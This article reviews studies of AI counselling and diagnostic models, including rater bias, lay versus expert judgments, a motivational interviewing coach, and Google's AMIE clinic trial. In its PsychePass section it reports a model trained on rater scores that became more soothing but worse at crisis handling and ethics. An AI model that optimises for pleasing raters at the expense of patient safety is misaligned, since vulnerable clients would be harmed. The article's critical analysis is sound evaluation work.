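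In one example of this conflict, a patient reported feeling anxious and sometimes hearing strange sounds. GPT-5.5 asked whether the sounds were like whispering in the ear or came from outside. Qwen3-14B expressed sympathy, assured the patient that they weren't alone and asked to hear more. The model raters scored GPT-5.5 at 1 for empathy and 4 for professionalism, and Qwen3-14B at 4 for empathy and 1 for professionalism. GPT-5.5 went on to find 90% of the recorded facts, and Qwen3-14B found 7.5%.

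A good clinician would do both. The experts' very low empathy scores don't necessarily mean that they treat patients coldly, since they may have seen little reason to console a simulated client.

*MentalHospital* reports that the experts led Baichuan-M2, a medical model, by 37 percentage points on the five measures based on the records. By the same averages, GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Baichuan-M2, so the experts led GPT-5.5, the best model, by about 36 points. GPT-5.5's main weakness in the interviews was the patient's mental status, meaning current mood, thinking and perception. It found 56% of the facts about this, compared with 85% of those about the main complaint.

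### What users notice and what experts notice

Users miss things too, so asking them may not fully correct for a rater's taste. *What Users Cannot See* had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts from people venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post once without a role, once as a close friend and once as a therapist.

Both roles made the replies more soothing. The friend was also more likely to agree with the writer's view of events, while the therapist more often offered a different one. If Marta wrote that her doctor was making a fuss about nothing, the friend might agree that doctors overreact. The therapist might say that the visit sounded unpleasant and ask what the blood test had shown.

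Ninety-four American adults then each compared the three replies to one post. On a scale from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, they rated the friend's reply 2.87 on average and the therapist's 2.78, well within the half-point margin the researchers had set in advance for equivalence. A majority of the lay raters noticed a form of endorsement in only 18 of the 30 cases where two clinically trained experts had both found it.

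Endorsement isn't always a fault, since a person who has been treated badly may need to hear it. The study also covers only first replies, its raters judged support offered to someone else, and it didn't measure how the replies affected the writers. It therefore shows that lay raters' preferences can fail to reflect a difference between two counsellors, but not that the difference does harm.

In *Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (Shenoi, Li and colleagues, 2026), 18 adults in Singapore played someone who gets too little exercise. They typed with three coaches for about 20 minutes each and judged these conversations themselves. The coaches were Aimi, a program that guides Llama 3.3 through the stages of motivational interviewing (MI); a human novice with a few days of training; and a scripted program that offered ready-made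 answers to click on. An MI expert coded every transcript. The table gives medians.

| | Aimi | Human novice | Scripted program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflections per question | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Complex reflections | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| Change talk by the client | 91% | 73% | 67% |
| Expert's overall rating (1–7) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Alliance, rated by participants (1–6) | 4.25 | 4.17 | 3.83 |
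| Empathy, rated by participants (1–5) | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.25 |

The expert's coding separated the coaches more clearly than the participants' ratings, which showed no significant overall difference. The participants may still have found one coach better, because a study of 18 people can miss a moderate difference. Slow replies also put the human coach at a disadvantage. The median reply took 38 seconds, compared with five for Aimi, and several participants lost patience.

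In written comments, participants complained that Aimi kept repeating their words back to them and answered requests for advice with more questions. Yet Aimi gave fewer than one reflection per question, and the MITI suggests at least one for fair practice. The comparison is rough because the study used a different coding scheme, but a rater following MI standards could well have rewarded the reflections that annoyed participants.

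Aimi's lead in change talk is also hard to interpret. Twelve of the 18 participants already met exercise guidelines, so most were giving reasons for a change they didn't need to make. Participants using the scripted program could only choose among answers its designers had written. Shenoi and colleagues used a single coder and could not fully randomise the order of the coaches. They describe the comparisons as exploratory.

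### Training a model on the verdicts

A gap between verdicts and good care matters more when developers train models on the verdicts. In PsychePass, Chen and colleagues used the tournament results to train a reward model, which scores any reply on a chosen dimension. They fitted it to the verdicts with the Bradley–Terry formula, assigning a strength to each reply instead of each interviewer.

Chen and colleagues then had Qwen3-8B, a small general model, write several replies to each client message, and compared every reply with the rest of its group:

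advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

If four replies to Marta score 1, 2, 2 and 3, their advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training makes replies like the one that scored 3 more likely and replies like the one that scored 1 less likely.

Chen and colleagues compared the trained model with the original on 100 new simulated clients. The trained model won 59.5% of the comparisons, lost 26.0% and tied 14.5%. Its win rate was 82% for empathy, compared with 31% for the original, and 92% for diversity of language, compared with 4%. But it got worse at handling crises, giving suggestions and keeping to professional ethics.

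Chen and colleagues suggest that general models tend to give direct advice and that training them for counselling weakens this tendency. They still consider the trained model effective for therapy. Their explanation is plausible, but the losses are serious because a client who has been saving up pills needs direct questions and a safety plan, and varied language cannot make up for their absence. A developer who looked only at the overall result would have released a counsellor that was more dangerous, though more pleasant to talk to.

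Training can also magnify a rater's bias. A rater that favours generic reassurance may misrank two interviewers, but a model trained on its ratings will learn to reassure everyone. Testing on new clients guards against memorised conversations but doesn't correct the bias, because the clients are still simulated and the rating standard is the same. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that simulation can't reproduce the unpredictability and emotional depth of real clients. A sensible precaution would be to set minimum standards for crisis handling and ethics that a model must meet regardless of its scores on other dimensions.

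### Patients in a clinic

The most informative recent study with actual patients tested AMIE, Google's diagnostic conversation system. In earlier tests with trained actors as patients, AMIE matched primary care clinicians and outperformed them in some respects. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults typed with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment in Boston. Google Research calls the study its first step beyond synthetic scenarios.

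A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one, though a supervisor clarified or corrected something on three occasions. Among the 98 patients who went on to their appointments, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses contained the final diagnosis in 88 cases (90%), and its first suggestion was right in 55 (56%).

Physicians who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and the clinicians' about equally. They found no significant difference in how safe or appropriate the treatment plans were, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. Most of AMIE's competence in simulation therefore carried over to the clinic, but it no longer outperformed clinicians.

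The comparison was uneven, however, because the clinicians could examine the patients and, if they had time, read AMIE's list before the appointment. AMIE's accuracy also tended to be higher in the 52 cases where no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis. These cases may have been simpler, or AMIE's suggestions may have influenced the diagnosis the clinician recorded.

Patients and physicians both judged the conversations favourably. On the questions both answered, the physicians who read the transcripts tended to give higher ratings than the patients who had taken part. Patients were least sure about confidentiality and about whether AMIE was honest and trustworthy, which are hard to judge for them from a transcript.

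The study rated only AMIE's conversations, so it can't confirm a ranking of interviewers. Brodeur and colleagues describe earlier work with real patients as either retrospective or limited to settings such as advice lines and intake before a specialist visit. A direct test would assign people seeking psychological help to two interviewer models that had already been ranked in simulation, and none of these studies did that.

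AMIE's trial also excluded mental health complaints, because no simulated study had validated the system for them. One such case got through the screening because the appointment record gave a different reason for the visit, and the patient's real concern came out only in the conversation with AMIE.
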